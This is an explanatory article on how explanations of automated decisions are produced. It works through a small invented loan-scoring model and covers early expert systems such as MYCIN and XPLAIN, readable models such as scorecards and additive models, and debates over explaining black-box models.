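# How explanations of automated decisions are generated for the people who use them

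## What it means to explain an automated decision

Banks, hospitals and employers use software to help decide whom to lend to, which diagnosis to consider and which job candidates to interview. Such software is called a *decision system* because it turns data about a case into a decision or a recommendation. Within the system, a *model* computes a score or a class from inputs called *features*, such as an applicant's income. The *score* is a number that the system converts into a decision, often by comparing it with a threshold. Many models come from machine learning, in which an algorithm fits the model to past cases instead of a person writing the formula by hand. These models are often too large for anyone to read. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that develops methods for telling people why a system gave its answer.

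*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as a presentation of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms a human can understand. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) separates the information a system provides about the cause of its output from the understanding a person gains from it. For example, a customer may still not understand a bank's decision after receiving plenty of information about it.

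Tomsett and colleagues also count the training data, the interface and the documentation as part of the system, along with the model. This matters when something goes wrong. If a clerk enters another customer's missed payment in an applicant's file, the model may process the file correctly, and an accurate account of the model will then describe a wrong decision.

### A loan model with three features

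A small invented loan model makes the methods easy to compare, because anyone can check an explanation of it by arithmetic. H is 1 if the applicant has a high income and 0 if not. S is 1 if the applicant has savings, and M is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment. The model computes

Score = 40 + 20H + 10S + 20HS − 30M

and the bank approves any score of at least 60. The term 20HS is an *interaction*: it adds 20 points only when high income and savings occur together. Savings are therefore worth 10 points to an applicant with a low income and 30 points to one with a high income.

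Ana has a high income, no savings and a missed payment. Her score is 40 + 20 − 30 = 30, and the bank refuses her. Only eight kinds of applicant are possible:

| High income (H) | Savings (S) | Missed payment (M) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | Refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 60 | Approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 30 | Refuse (Ana) |
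| 1 | 1 | 0 | 90 | Approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 60 | Approve |

Models in commercial use are far bigger. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a fraud-detection model that takes in 87 features and combines 250 decision trees, which are branching sequences of tests. It must score each transaction and explain the result within a fifth of a second. Even if every feature were a yes or no, a table listing the model's output for every possible input would have about 1.5 × 10²⁶ rows, too many to print.

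### Who is asking

Tomsett and colleagues argue that asking whether a system is interpretable makes little sense without asking to whom. They describe six roles that people have in relation to a system, including auditors who examine it and people whose data was used to train it. Most of the research concerns the people the decisions are about, the people who make decisions with the system's help, and the developers.

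Ana wants to know why the bank turned her down, and whether she can change or challenge the result. In some places the law gives her a right to reasons. She probably knows little about lending and less about statistics, so telling her that the interaction coefficient is 20 will not help. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that in credit scoring generally, explanations that stop at technical details do not give applicants knowledge they can act on.

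By contrast, a loan officer who sees the score of 30 must decide whether to follow the recommendation this time. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) describes such users as knowing the field well but having little technical knowledge. The officer may know that Ana missed her payment while she was in hospital, which none of the model's features record. If the explanation names the missed payment, the officer can take her hospital stay into account. However, not every officer has the power to do so. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a bank's customer-facing staff may do no more than pass on a decision whose logic senior employees have already fixed.

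The developer wants to know whether the model works as intended and where it fails. The interaction between income and savings might reflect a real pattern in repayment or a coincidence in the data. To find out which, the developer needs detail that would overwhelm Ana.

These interests can conflict. As Tomsett and colleagues note, a lender may worry that applicants who understand the system will game it. An applicant who learned how many points savings add could borrow money from a relative for a week and gain 30 points without becoming any more likely to repay the loan.

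Roles are only a rough guide to what people want to know, since the same person asks different things at different times. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, Liao and Varshney (2022) give the example of a doctor who wants an overview of a risk model when it first arrives and later wants the reasons for one patient's score. They also report that interviews with 20 designers, covering 16 applications, produced more than 50 user questions in nine groups. Some are about how the model works overall, why it gave this output, why it did not give another, or what would change the output. Others are about how often the model is right or what data it learned from. The list comes second-hand from designers, but it shows that much of what users want to know can't be answered by explaining how a model works.

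### Kinds of explanation

A *local* explanation covers one decision, and a *global* explanation covers how the model behaves in general. Nauta and colleagues write a local explanation as e(f(x)) and a global one as e(f), where f is the model, x the input and e the explanation method. For Ana, a local explanation might be that the missed payment took 30 points off her score. A global explanation is that the bank lends only to people with high incomes, except those who have both a missed payment and no savings. This is true of all eight rows. Dhar and colleagues match global methods with developers and auditors, and local methods with decision-makers and the people affected. The match is loose. Ana would learn more from the global explanation here than from the local one, but only because the model is tiny.

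The loan model is *readable by design*. Its formula is the explanation, or in the notation above, e = f. For the fraud model's 250 trees, a separate method has to compute an explanation afterwards, called a *post-hoc* explanation. Post-hoc methods usually approximate, as Liao and Varshney stress, so they can be wrong about the model. The loan formula is exact, but people can still misread it. Someone who sees "10S" and concludes that savings would have brought Ana 10 points is off by 20 points. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) also warn, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone verifies it. Their example is attention, a component of many language models that assigns weights to the words of a text. Researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation, but later studies cast doubt on that.

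Some post-hoc methods need only a model's inputs and outputs. An outsider who could submit applications to the loan model and see the scores would need eight attempts to recover the whole table, without seeing the formula. With the fraud model, the outsider could only sample and would have to choose which transactions to try. Other methods use the model's internals, such as the gradient in a neural network, which measures how fast the output changes as an input changes. According to Dhar and colleagues, these methods give finer detail about the particular model but require full access to it. A bank that rents its scoring software may not have that access.

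An explanation is *faithful* if it is true of how the model works or behaves, and *plausible* if it convinces the person who reads it. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on distinguishing the two because an explanation can be one without the other. For example, "The bank refused Ana because her income is too low" is plausible because people expect a bank to give such a reason, but it is false, since her income is high and earned her 20 points. The statement that savings count three times as much for the well paid as for the badly paid sounds odd, but it is true.

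Nauta and colleagues point out that when an explanation looks odd, the fault may lie in either the model or the explanation. Suppose that the bank's model, through some flaw in its data, subtracted points for savings. A faithful explanation would report this, and a reader would probably conclude that the explanation was broken. Looking harder at the explanation will not settle where the fault lies, so separate tests of faithfulness are needed. Jacovi and Goldberg worry instead about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, which they write may be the worst case of all. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing account of it, and who takes the account for the model's actual reasoning.

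Some people use the word "explanation" more loosely. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) summarises a 2025 seminar at which the computer scientist Peter Clark defined explanations as arguments for why a conclusion is valid, whether or not they reflect what the model did. A sound argument of this kind can help someone who only needs to know whether to accept the conclusion. But it is closer to what others call a justification, and it gives Ana no information about what affected her score.

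### Why did the bank refuse Ana?

Even when the whole table is visible, this question has more than one correct answer because of how people ask for explanations. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and concluded that everyday explanations are *contrastive*. People ask why P happened rather than Q, where Q is something they expected or can easily imagine. Miller follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in calling P the *fact* and Q the *foil*.

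Whether an answer is useful depends on the foil, the alternative the questioner has in mind, which often goes unstated. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, ask why Mr Jones opened the window. "Because he was hot" is a good enough answer if the alternative was to leave it shut. It is useless if the alternative was to turn on the air conditioner, since being hot explains that just as well. It also does not explain why Ms Smith, who sat nearer, did not open the window.

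Lipton's rule is to answer by citing a difference, meaning a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. Applying this rule to the loan table gives a different answer for each person Ana is compared with.

Ana, Ben, Carla and Dan all have high incomes. Ana has no savings and a missed payment, and the bank refused her a loan with a score of 30. Ben has no savings either, but he has no missed payment, so he scores 60 and gets his loan. Compared with Ben, Ana was refused because of the missed payment. Carla has a missed payment too, but she has savings and also scores 60. Compared with Carla, Ana was refused because she has no savings. Dan has savings and no missed payment, and he scores 90. Each of these two differences between him and Ana is worth 30 points, and either one alone would have raised her score to 60.

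Ana would probably say that her foil is approval, meaning she wants to know why the bank refused her rather than approved her. That foil is less specific than it seems, because the bank approves three kinds of applicant and someone still has to choose which kind to compare her with. She might instead compare herself with her own situation last year, before the missed payment, and then the answer is the same as in the comparison with Ben.

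One could try to explain the decision without a comparison. Lipton argued that answering "why P rather than not-P?" requires giving all the causes of P. For Ana, these are the starting 40 points, the 20 for income, the points she missed by having no savings, the 30 lost for the missed payment, and the bank's choice of 60 as the threshold. A shorter explanation is that having no savings and a missed payment guarantees a refusal, whatever the income. Both explanations are also correct.

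People rarely want a full list of causes. Miller's survey finds that they select one or two from many and treat those as the explanation. Their choices follow regular patterns, such as favouring abnormal causes. Asked why the space shuttle Challenger exploded, people cite the faulty seals and not the oxygen in the air, though the explosion needed both. In one experiment, participants read about a man who came home too late to save his wife, and were asked which event they would undo. They overwhelmingly chose his decision to stop at a bar over delays he could not control.

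People will see Ana's missed payment as *the* reason if most applicants have no savings, but they will see her lack of savings as the reason if missed payments and savings are both common, even though the table is the same in both cases. The habit of picking out past misdeeds may also be unhelpful to Ana, because she can start saving tomorrow but cannot pay last year's bill on time.

It is less certain how far these findings apply to software, because most of the experiments concern accidents and other people's conduct. Miller relies on other researchers' argument that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and so will expect explanations of the same form from them. The philosophy is also disputed. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive and thinks that older theories could account for them even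 if they were. Miller also cites others who hold that some questions have no hidden foil and come from curiosity about how something happened. A developer who wants to follow a score through every step of the computation is asking such a question.

Despite these objections, contrast is still practical, because an answer about one difference between two cases is easier to produce and to take in than a complete account. But whoever writes the explanation has to choose which difference to mention. "You missed a payment" and "you have no savings" are equally faithful to the model, so a bank could give either, and it might prefer the one that sounds more like the customer's fault. Miller even allows that when the aim is to win a user's trust, persuading may sometimes matter more than conveying the true cause. That trade-off is bad for a refused applicant, who may spend months acting on what the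 bank told her.

### Research without the users

Much early work on explaining machine learning took little account of this. *Explanation User Interfaces*, a 2025 review by Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, finds that most researchers relied on their own intuition about what makes an explanation good, and treated explanation "primarily as an algorithmic problem". Miller, Howe and Sonenberg had made the same criticism in 2017, arguing that experts were building explanations for themselves. Of the 14 relevant papers they could score from a workshop's reading list, four had tested anything against data on human behaviour.

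That sample is tiny, and larger counts disagree about how often explanations are tested with people. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at major conferences between 2014 and 2020. One in five tested the method with users, and one in three offered only hand-picked examples as evidence. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) counted 128 papers with human validation out of 18,254, or 0.7%. They searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation", so they would miss a paper whose abstract mentions only "participants". The one-in-five figure is the better guide for papers that propose a method, but even by that count, most methods were published without evidence that they help people understand.

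The US defence research agency DARPA launched a programme on explainable AI in May 2017. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that it aimed to produce systems that end users could understand and appropriately trust, and that it required experiments with people to judge the explanations. One of its teams, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, later reported in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) that people form "fantastically wrong mental models" of AI systems, and that these mistaken ideas of how a system works are often hard to correct.

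## Replaying the rules of an expert system

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on which bacteria were probably causing a patient's infection and which drugs to prescribe. It was an *expert system*, a program that applies rules collected from human specialists. Since people had written every rule, MYCIN could explain a conclusion by printing the rules that had produced it.

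Replaying rules began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the project, recalls that Edward Shortliffe had added a command called RULE, which displayed, in LISP code, the rule the program was considering. The group saw that doctors could use the same display if it were in English. Randall Davis then renamed the command WHY and added a second one, HOW, in work that grew into his thesis program, TEIRESIAS. The team later surveyed 200 physicians, who ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for such a system. The survey did not test whether explanations helped them.

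### From rules to English

Each MYCIN rule has a conclusion and a premise made up of one or more clauses. Rule 009, for example, concludes that an organism is *Neisseria* if it is round and gram-negative, one of the two results of a standard laboratory staining test. The conclusion has a *certainty factor* of 0.8, which measures how strongly to believe it when the premise is definitely true.

*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how the program put such rules into English. Rule writers built the rules from only 60 building blocks, called primitives. Rule 009 uses three of them: one joins clauses with "and", one tests whether an attribute has a certain value, and one draws a conclusion. Every primitive had a template with blanks, which the program filled with the English names of the organism, the attribute and the value. The program could therefore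 explain any new rule made of standard primitives without extra work from the person who added it.

MYCIN worked backwards from goals. To identify an organism, it tried the rules whose conclusions concerned its identity. When a premise depended on an unknown fact, finding that fact became a subgoal, which MYCIN pursued by trying more rules or asking the doctor. It recorded these steps in a *history tree*. Each node represented a goal and listed the question MYCIN asked or the rules it tried, whether each rule succeeded, and what caused any failure. Each subgoal was placed below the goal whose rule required it.

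### WHY goes up the tree and HOW goes down

In a consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, question 15 is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY instead of answering. The program moves up one level in the tree and responds that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It then prints Rule 037, divided into what has been established and what is still to be established. The organism is already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.

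Asking WHY a second time gives the reason one level up. The category matters because Rule 003 identifies the organism by comparing it with members of that category. Further WHYs would lead towards the main goal of the consultation.

HOW goes the other way, from a conclusion back to the evidence for it. The clauses in the printout are numbered, so the doctor can type HOW 1.3 to ask how the program established that the organism grows with or without oxygen. The answer is that Rule 027 gave this conclusion a certainty of 0.8 and gave 0.2 to the alternative, that the organism cannot grow in oxygen. If the doctor types HOW 1.1 to ask about the gram stain, the reply is "You said so", with a reference to question 11. The program cannot trace this further because its only evidence is the doctor's entry. A doctor who had mistyped the result at question 11 could find the mistake this way.

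The doctor could also type questions in English, including questions about why the program had not reached a conclusion. When asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, MYCIN found the one rule that could have identified it, Rule 033, and reported that the rule requires a round organism, whereas this one was a rod. This is a contrastive explanation, the kind Miller later found people want. Streptococcus is the foil, and the answer gives a condition for it that this case did not meet. The language processing was crude, with about 50 sentence patterns and a dictionary of roughly 1,400 words. According to the project's retrospective, MYCIN took no account of earlier exchanges, and some simple questions could mean four or five different things depending on what the user already knew.

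These explanations were faithful because the program printed the same rules that it ran. However, programmers had built their own knowledge of the *interpreter*, the part of MYCIN that selects and applies rules, into the routines that answered questions. Those routines did not read the interpreter's code, so a later change to it could have made some answers false.

Almost all commercial expert-system shells adopted this method, according to Tong in *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System*. A shell is an expert system without the rules, which the buyer supplies.

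### What the rules leave out

After working on MYCIN's explanations, William Clancey built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. He expected to reuse the explanation facility largely unchanged, but it helped students surprisingly little. Clancey (1983) explains why in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*.

His best-known example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN can explain such a decision by printing the rule and the child's age, and both are accurate. The medical reason for the rule is that the drug collects in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. MYCIN gives the right advice without this reason, but users can't get the reason by typing WHY or HOW, because nothing in the program connects age with bones or bones with teeth.

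The reason for the rule matters when the rule gives the wrong advice. Clancey points out that the infection might kill the child, while tetracycline won't, so a doctor may have to prescribe the drug and accept the damage to the teeth. A student who knows only the rule can't tell that the harm it prevents can be less serious than the infection.

Clancey found that physicians very often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct, so asking them would not always supply the missing reasons. It is also unclear where an explanation should stop, since the tetracycline explanation soon gets into chemical bonding. Some satisfying reasons are also false. Medical students long learned that bacteria "eat glucose", which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Biologists have since discredited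 that account, though it still works as a memory aid.

Some rules are misleading even when the program prints them in full. One links alcoholism to particular meningitis bacteria, but only if the patient is over 17. The age limit keeps the program from asking about a child's drinking, on the assumption that children are not alcoholics. But the printed rule lists age alongside alcoholism, as if both were medical evidence for the bacteria.

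The order of MYCIN's questions causes similar trouble. In one consultation that Clancey reproduces, the program asks about neurosurgery, then crowded living conditions, alcoholism, hospital infection, two throat and ear conditions, removal of the spleen, and burns. This sequence follows no diagnostic strategy. MYCIN tried the relevant rules in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. The rule authors did plan other parts of the sequence, arranging their clauses so that the program established that there was an infection before it considered meningitis, and considered meningitis before asking whether bacteria had caused it. The trace looks the same in either case, so a student cannot tell which parts of the order reflect a diagnostic strategy.

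Clancey addressed this by rebuilding the rules as a new system, NEOMYCIN, which states the strategy separately in general rules, such as one for considering common causes of a disease before unusual ones. His team spent many hours with the people who wrote the original rules to find out what each clause was for.

### Keeping the reasons

William Swartout met the same problem in the Digitalis Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. The drug strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but too much is poisonous, and some patients are unusually sensitive to it. A doctor who asked why the program needed a blood calcium level was told that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking the one due to calcium. Swartout (1981) objects in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* that this gives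 no reason to think calcium affects sensitivity. He compares the program to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder does. The programmers had known the reason but left it out because the program ran well without it.

Swartout's answer was XPLAIN, a system that writes the advice program itself and keeps a record of how it did so. It starts from two bodies of knowledge. The *domain model* holds facts about causes. High calcium, low potassium and excess digitalis all make it more likely that the wrong part of the heart will take over setting its rhythm, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. The *domain principles* are general methods for acting on such facts. One of them, in simplified form, has three parts:

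- **Goal:** anticipate the toxic effects of a drug.

- **Pattern:** a finding in the patient can cause a dangerous change that too much of the drug can also cause.
- **Method:** if the finding is present, reduce the dose; otherwise, maintain it.

XPLAIN searches the domain model for findings that fit the pattern, and both high calcium and low potassium do. It puts each into the method, which produces two specific instructions for digitalis. It then breaks each instruction into smaller steps until it reaches basic operations such as multiplication. XPLAIN stores the resulting tree, which runs from "administer digitalis" down to the arithmetic, along with the principles that generated each step.

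When a doctor now asks why the program asks for the potassium level, the program builds its answer from three parts of this record. The goal above the question shows that the program is anticipating digitalis toxicity. The pattern, filled in with matching facts from the domain model, gives the medical reason, which is that low potassium and excess digitalis have the same dangerous effect on the heart. The method gives the action, which is to lower the dose. If the doctor then asks about calcium, the program gives a shorter answer and points out the similarity to potassium.

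A programmer could have stored the same medical reason in the old program as text. But as Swartout notes, people can change the code and forget to update the text, so that the two no longer match. In XPLAIN, the reason and the code come from the same principle.

XPLAIN requires someone to write down the facts and principles precisely enough for a machine to build a program from them. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, reports that the system had recreated major portions of the Digitalis Advisor. The missing parts included the routines that judge whether the patient is improving and the model of how the body excretes the drug. Programmers can write such parts by hand, but XPLAIN can then only describe what the code does. Swartout doubts that there is an easier way. A system that inferred the reasons behind existing code would need much the same medical knowledge, and its inferences would be ambiguous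 wherever the code fitted more than one reason.

The extra work also exposed a mistake in the old program, which treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as increasing patients' sensitivity to digitalis. Swartout could not derive this from the principle for anticipating toxicity. According to the medical literature, myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body. The program should therefore have accounted for the disease in a different part of the calculation.

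XPLAIN still cannot justify the domain model itself. It can cite the effect of low potassium on the heart, but it cannot give evidence for that effect. If the model contained a false causal link, XPLAIN would write a program that gave bad advice and then justify the advice with the same false link.

XPLAIN's successor was the Explainable Expert Systems framework, which DARPA funded decades before its 2017 programme. In *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems*, Neches, Swartout and Moore blame both poor explanations and difficult maintenance on the failure to record the knowledge and reasoning behind a system's design. In *Explanations in knowledge systems*, Swartout, Paris and Moore say the framework captures justifications and general problem-solving strategies. It also describes the system's terminology, which XPLAIN had not covered. Neither a trace nor a medical justification clears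 up confusion about terms. In Swartout's informal trials of the Digitalis Advisor in 1979, for example, one user did not know whether "stable" kidney function meant normal or merely unchanging.

### Tracing and justifying Ana's refusal

A *trace* lists the steps by which a system reached its output, while a *justification* gives reasons for thinking those steps are sound. For Ana's loan, the trace is the sum 40 + 20 − 30 = 30, followed by the comparison with the threshold of 60. If Ana could type HOW next to the missed payment, the answer would point her to the entry in her file, and she could check whether the clerk had the right customer.

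The trace does not show Ana why a missed payment subtracts 30 points rather than 10, or why the bank sets the threshold at 60. If the bank had kept a record like XPLAIN's, the domain model might list money trouble as a cause of both missed payments and loan defaults. A principle might then subtract points for any finding that shares a cause with default. An officer who knows that Ana missed her payment because she was in hospital could see that the reason for the penalty does not apply to her. Because the record gives the rule's purpose, the officer would know when to set it aside, like the doctor who prescribes tetracycline to a dangerously ill child.

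Such a record is possible only if somebody had reasons in the first place. If an algorithm fitted the loan formula to past cases, nobody decided that savings should count for more when income is high. The 20HS term is there because it improved the fit. The bank could point to the repayment figures, but they would be a weak justification. Clancey, borrowing a term from the researchers Szolovits and Pauker, calls this kind of support an *empirical association*, meaning a correlation whose underlying process nobody understands. Rule lists that algorithms learn from data also lack reasons, however easy they are to read. Someone at the bank, or a language model, could still write a sensible reason for the term afterwards, but that reason would have played no part in producing the score, whereas XPLAIN built its program from the reasons it later gave.

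## Models simple enough to read

An algorithm that fits rules to past cases doesn't produce reasons for them, but people may still be able to read the resulting model. A model is *readable* to someone who can compute its output by hand, see how much each part contributes, and predict how the output would change if an input changed. Readability depends as much on the model's size as on its form. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that people can hold only about seven items in mind at once, and that what counts as interpretable differs from field to field.

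### Scorecards, trees and rule lists

A *scorecard* adds up whole-number points. Rudin reproduces a five-line scorecard that estimates the risk of a new arrest within three years of leaving prison. Someone released at 24 with two earlier arrests, neither under a local by-law, gets one point for age and one for the arrests, which gives an estimated risk of 73.1%. Someone released at 25 with the same record gets no point for age, and the estimate drops to 50%. Anyone can do this sum and can also object that a one-year difference in age should not matter so much.

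An algorithm called RiskSLIM chose the scorecard's lines and points. It searches combinations of whole-number points from −10 to 10 for the one that best balances accuracy against the number of lines. One of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to build a scorecard by hand.

A *decision tree* for the loan model starts with income, and a low income means refusal. High earners with savings are approved. For high earners without savings, the decision depends on whether they have missed a payment. Following Ana's path takes three steps, but the effect of a single feature is harder to see than on a scorecard because it depends on the branch. For example, savings make no difference for low earners. Each extra level can double the number of paths, so only shallow trees are readable.

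A *rule list* is a chain of if-then rules in which the first match decides. Rudin's example, which an algorithm called CORELS learned from Florida data, predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

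where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to earn its place.

The loan model's decisions can be written as one exact rule: approve if income is high and the applicant has either savings or no missed payment. The rule is correct for all eight kinds of applicant, but it leaves out their scores. It doesn't distinguish Dan's 90 points from Ben's 60, and the bank would need a new rule if it raised its threshold to 70.

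### Additive models

An *additive model* replaces a scorecard's fixed points with curves. Its general form, with pairwise terms, is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome and β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve showing one feature's contribution at each of its values, and each fᵢⱼ is a grid showing the extra contribution of a pair of features. The function g adapts the sum to the kind of outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, the contributions add up to log odds, which a standard formula converts into a probability. The loan model has this form, with a baseline of 40, one term each for H, S and M, and 20HS as its only pairwise term.

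The *explainable boosting machine* (EBM) is a widely used method for fitting such models. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first version as part of a free software package. As an example, suppose that the algorithm has to learn the eight scores in the loan table and that all eight kinds of applicant are equally common.

1. The algorithm starts from the average outcome, which is 45.
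2. It takes one feature and fits a tiny tree to the *residuals*, the differences between the true outcomes and the current predictions. High earners average 15 points above the baseline and low earners 15 below.
3. It adds only a small fraction of that correction. At the default rate of 0.04, listed in InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, the income curve moves by 0.6 points in each direction.
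4. It recalculates the residuals, moves to the next feature and keeps going round, often for thousands of rounds, until predictions for held-out cases stop improving. Because the steps are so small, the order of the features hardly matters. Each feature's trees add up to its curve. Income ends at +15 or −15, savings at +10 or −10, and the missed payment at −15, or +15 for a clean record.
5. It freezes the curves and looks for pairs that explain the remaining error. A method called FAST, which Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, makes one cut in each of two features. This divides the cases into four groups, and FAST measures how much error the four group averages would remove.
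6. It fits the best-ranked pairs in the same small steps.

The curves alone give Carla 45 + 15 + 10 − 15 = 55 points, so the bank would wrongly refuse her. Their totals are 5 points too low for applicants who have both a high income and savings, or neither, and 5 points too high for everyone else. Adding the income-savings pair removes all of this error, while adding either of the other two pairs removes none, so FAST ranks income-savings first. With that pair added, Carla gets her 60 points and Ana gets 45 + 15 − 10 − 15 − 5 = 30.

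This version gives the same scores as the bank's formula but is easy to misread. Savings are worth 10 points to a low earner and 30 to a high earner, but the savings curve shows only the average, a rise of 20 points from −10 to +10. To get the figure for either earner, a reader has to combine the curve with the grid for income and savings.

Pairwise terms can greatly improve accuracy. On a letter-recognition dataset, Lou and colleagues report an error rate of 17.8% with curves alone and 8.6% with pairs added. A *random forest*, which averages many large trees, had an error rate of 6.2%.

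### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a research project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate method produced readable rules, including one that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

The pattern did exist in the data. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues), hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used the prediction to send these patients home would have removed the care that made their risk look low.

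The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to correct that pattern, but they could not tell what else the networks had got wrong. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The team therefore chose logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, although it was less accurate.

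Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with pairwise terms to data on 14,199 patients from the project. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The original project had not noticed these two effects, which may have the same cause as the asthma effect. An expert can correct such a term by setting its curve to zero or redrawing it. The readable model was also slightly more accurate than the others they tried, with an AUC of 0.858, against 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random survivor.

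Reading the model revealed the pattern, but explaining it took people who knew how hospitals treated asthma. Whether the pattern is a mistake depends on the model's purpose. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) considers the same model good for a health insurer but says it needs repair before it guides treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients who get the usual care, while a doctor needs to know what would happen without it.

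### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

A *black box* is a model that people cannot read because it is too complicated or its owner keeps it secret. Rudin argues from five premises that, for high-stakes decisions, organisations should stop trying to explain black boxes and use readable models instead.

She first calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth. On structured data (tables whose columns have a clear meaning), she finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score based on more than 130 factors, which US courts use in bail and parole decisions. On the Florida data, the three-rule list above had similar error rates. Another example is a 2018 credit-scoring competition whose organizers asked for black boxes with explanations. A readable additive model did just as well and won a prize.

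Current benchmarks do show a gap. *TabArena* (2025) compares methods on tabular data using Elo ratings. After several versions were tuned and averaged, the EBM was rated 1,292 and LightGBM, which boosts trees that can combine many features, was rated 1,532. A 400-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 91% (*TabPFN-3*, 2026), so LightGBM should beat the EBM about 80% of the time with its 240-point lead. Elo ratings don't reflect the size of a win, so *TabArena* also compares each method's error with that of the best method on each dataset. The best method's error was on average 14.4% lower than the EBM's and 8.3% lower than LightGBM's.

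Newer methods are even more accurate. *Tabular foundation models* are neural networks that learn from a huge number of tables, most of them synthetic, and can then make predictions for a new table without retraining. *TabTune* (2025) puts their typical gain over boosted trees at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. These models are improving quickly. A new one that Cheng, Gao and colleagues presented in *TabAbax* (2026) beat TabPFN-3 on a benchmark of 99 methods but ranked only eleventh.

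These are averages, and on some problems the gap disappears. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an EBM with a foundation model called TabICL on heart-disease screening. The EBM scored 0.8430 and TabICL scored 0.8440, which the study treats as equivalent. The EBM took a tenth of a second to score 88,413 people, and TabICL took 19 minutes.

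Rudin also replies that a benchmark holds the data fixed, whereas analysts who can read a model can find and correct problems in the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, and reworking the data helped far more. The benchmarks do show that readable models are not always as accurate, but a bank has to fit both kinds and compare them to learn how much accuracy, if any, it would lose with a readable one. One of Rudin's policy proposals would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A stricter one would ban the black box if a readable model performed equally well.

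Rudin's claim about accuracy is hardest to defend for images and text. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a short rule about pixels is useless. She points to neural networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as a bird's head with a typical sparrow's head, and add up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. But people can read only the final sum, because a deep network computes the similarities. For text, no readable model comes close to the accuracy of a large language model.

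Rudin's next premise is that explanations of black boxes cannot be completely faithful, because a completely faithful explanation could replace the black box. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) repeat this argument in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the reader does not know which. It may also rely on different features from the model. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

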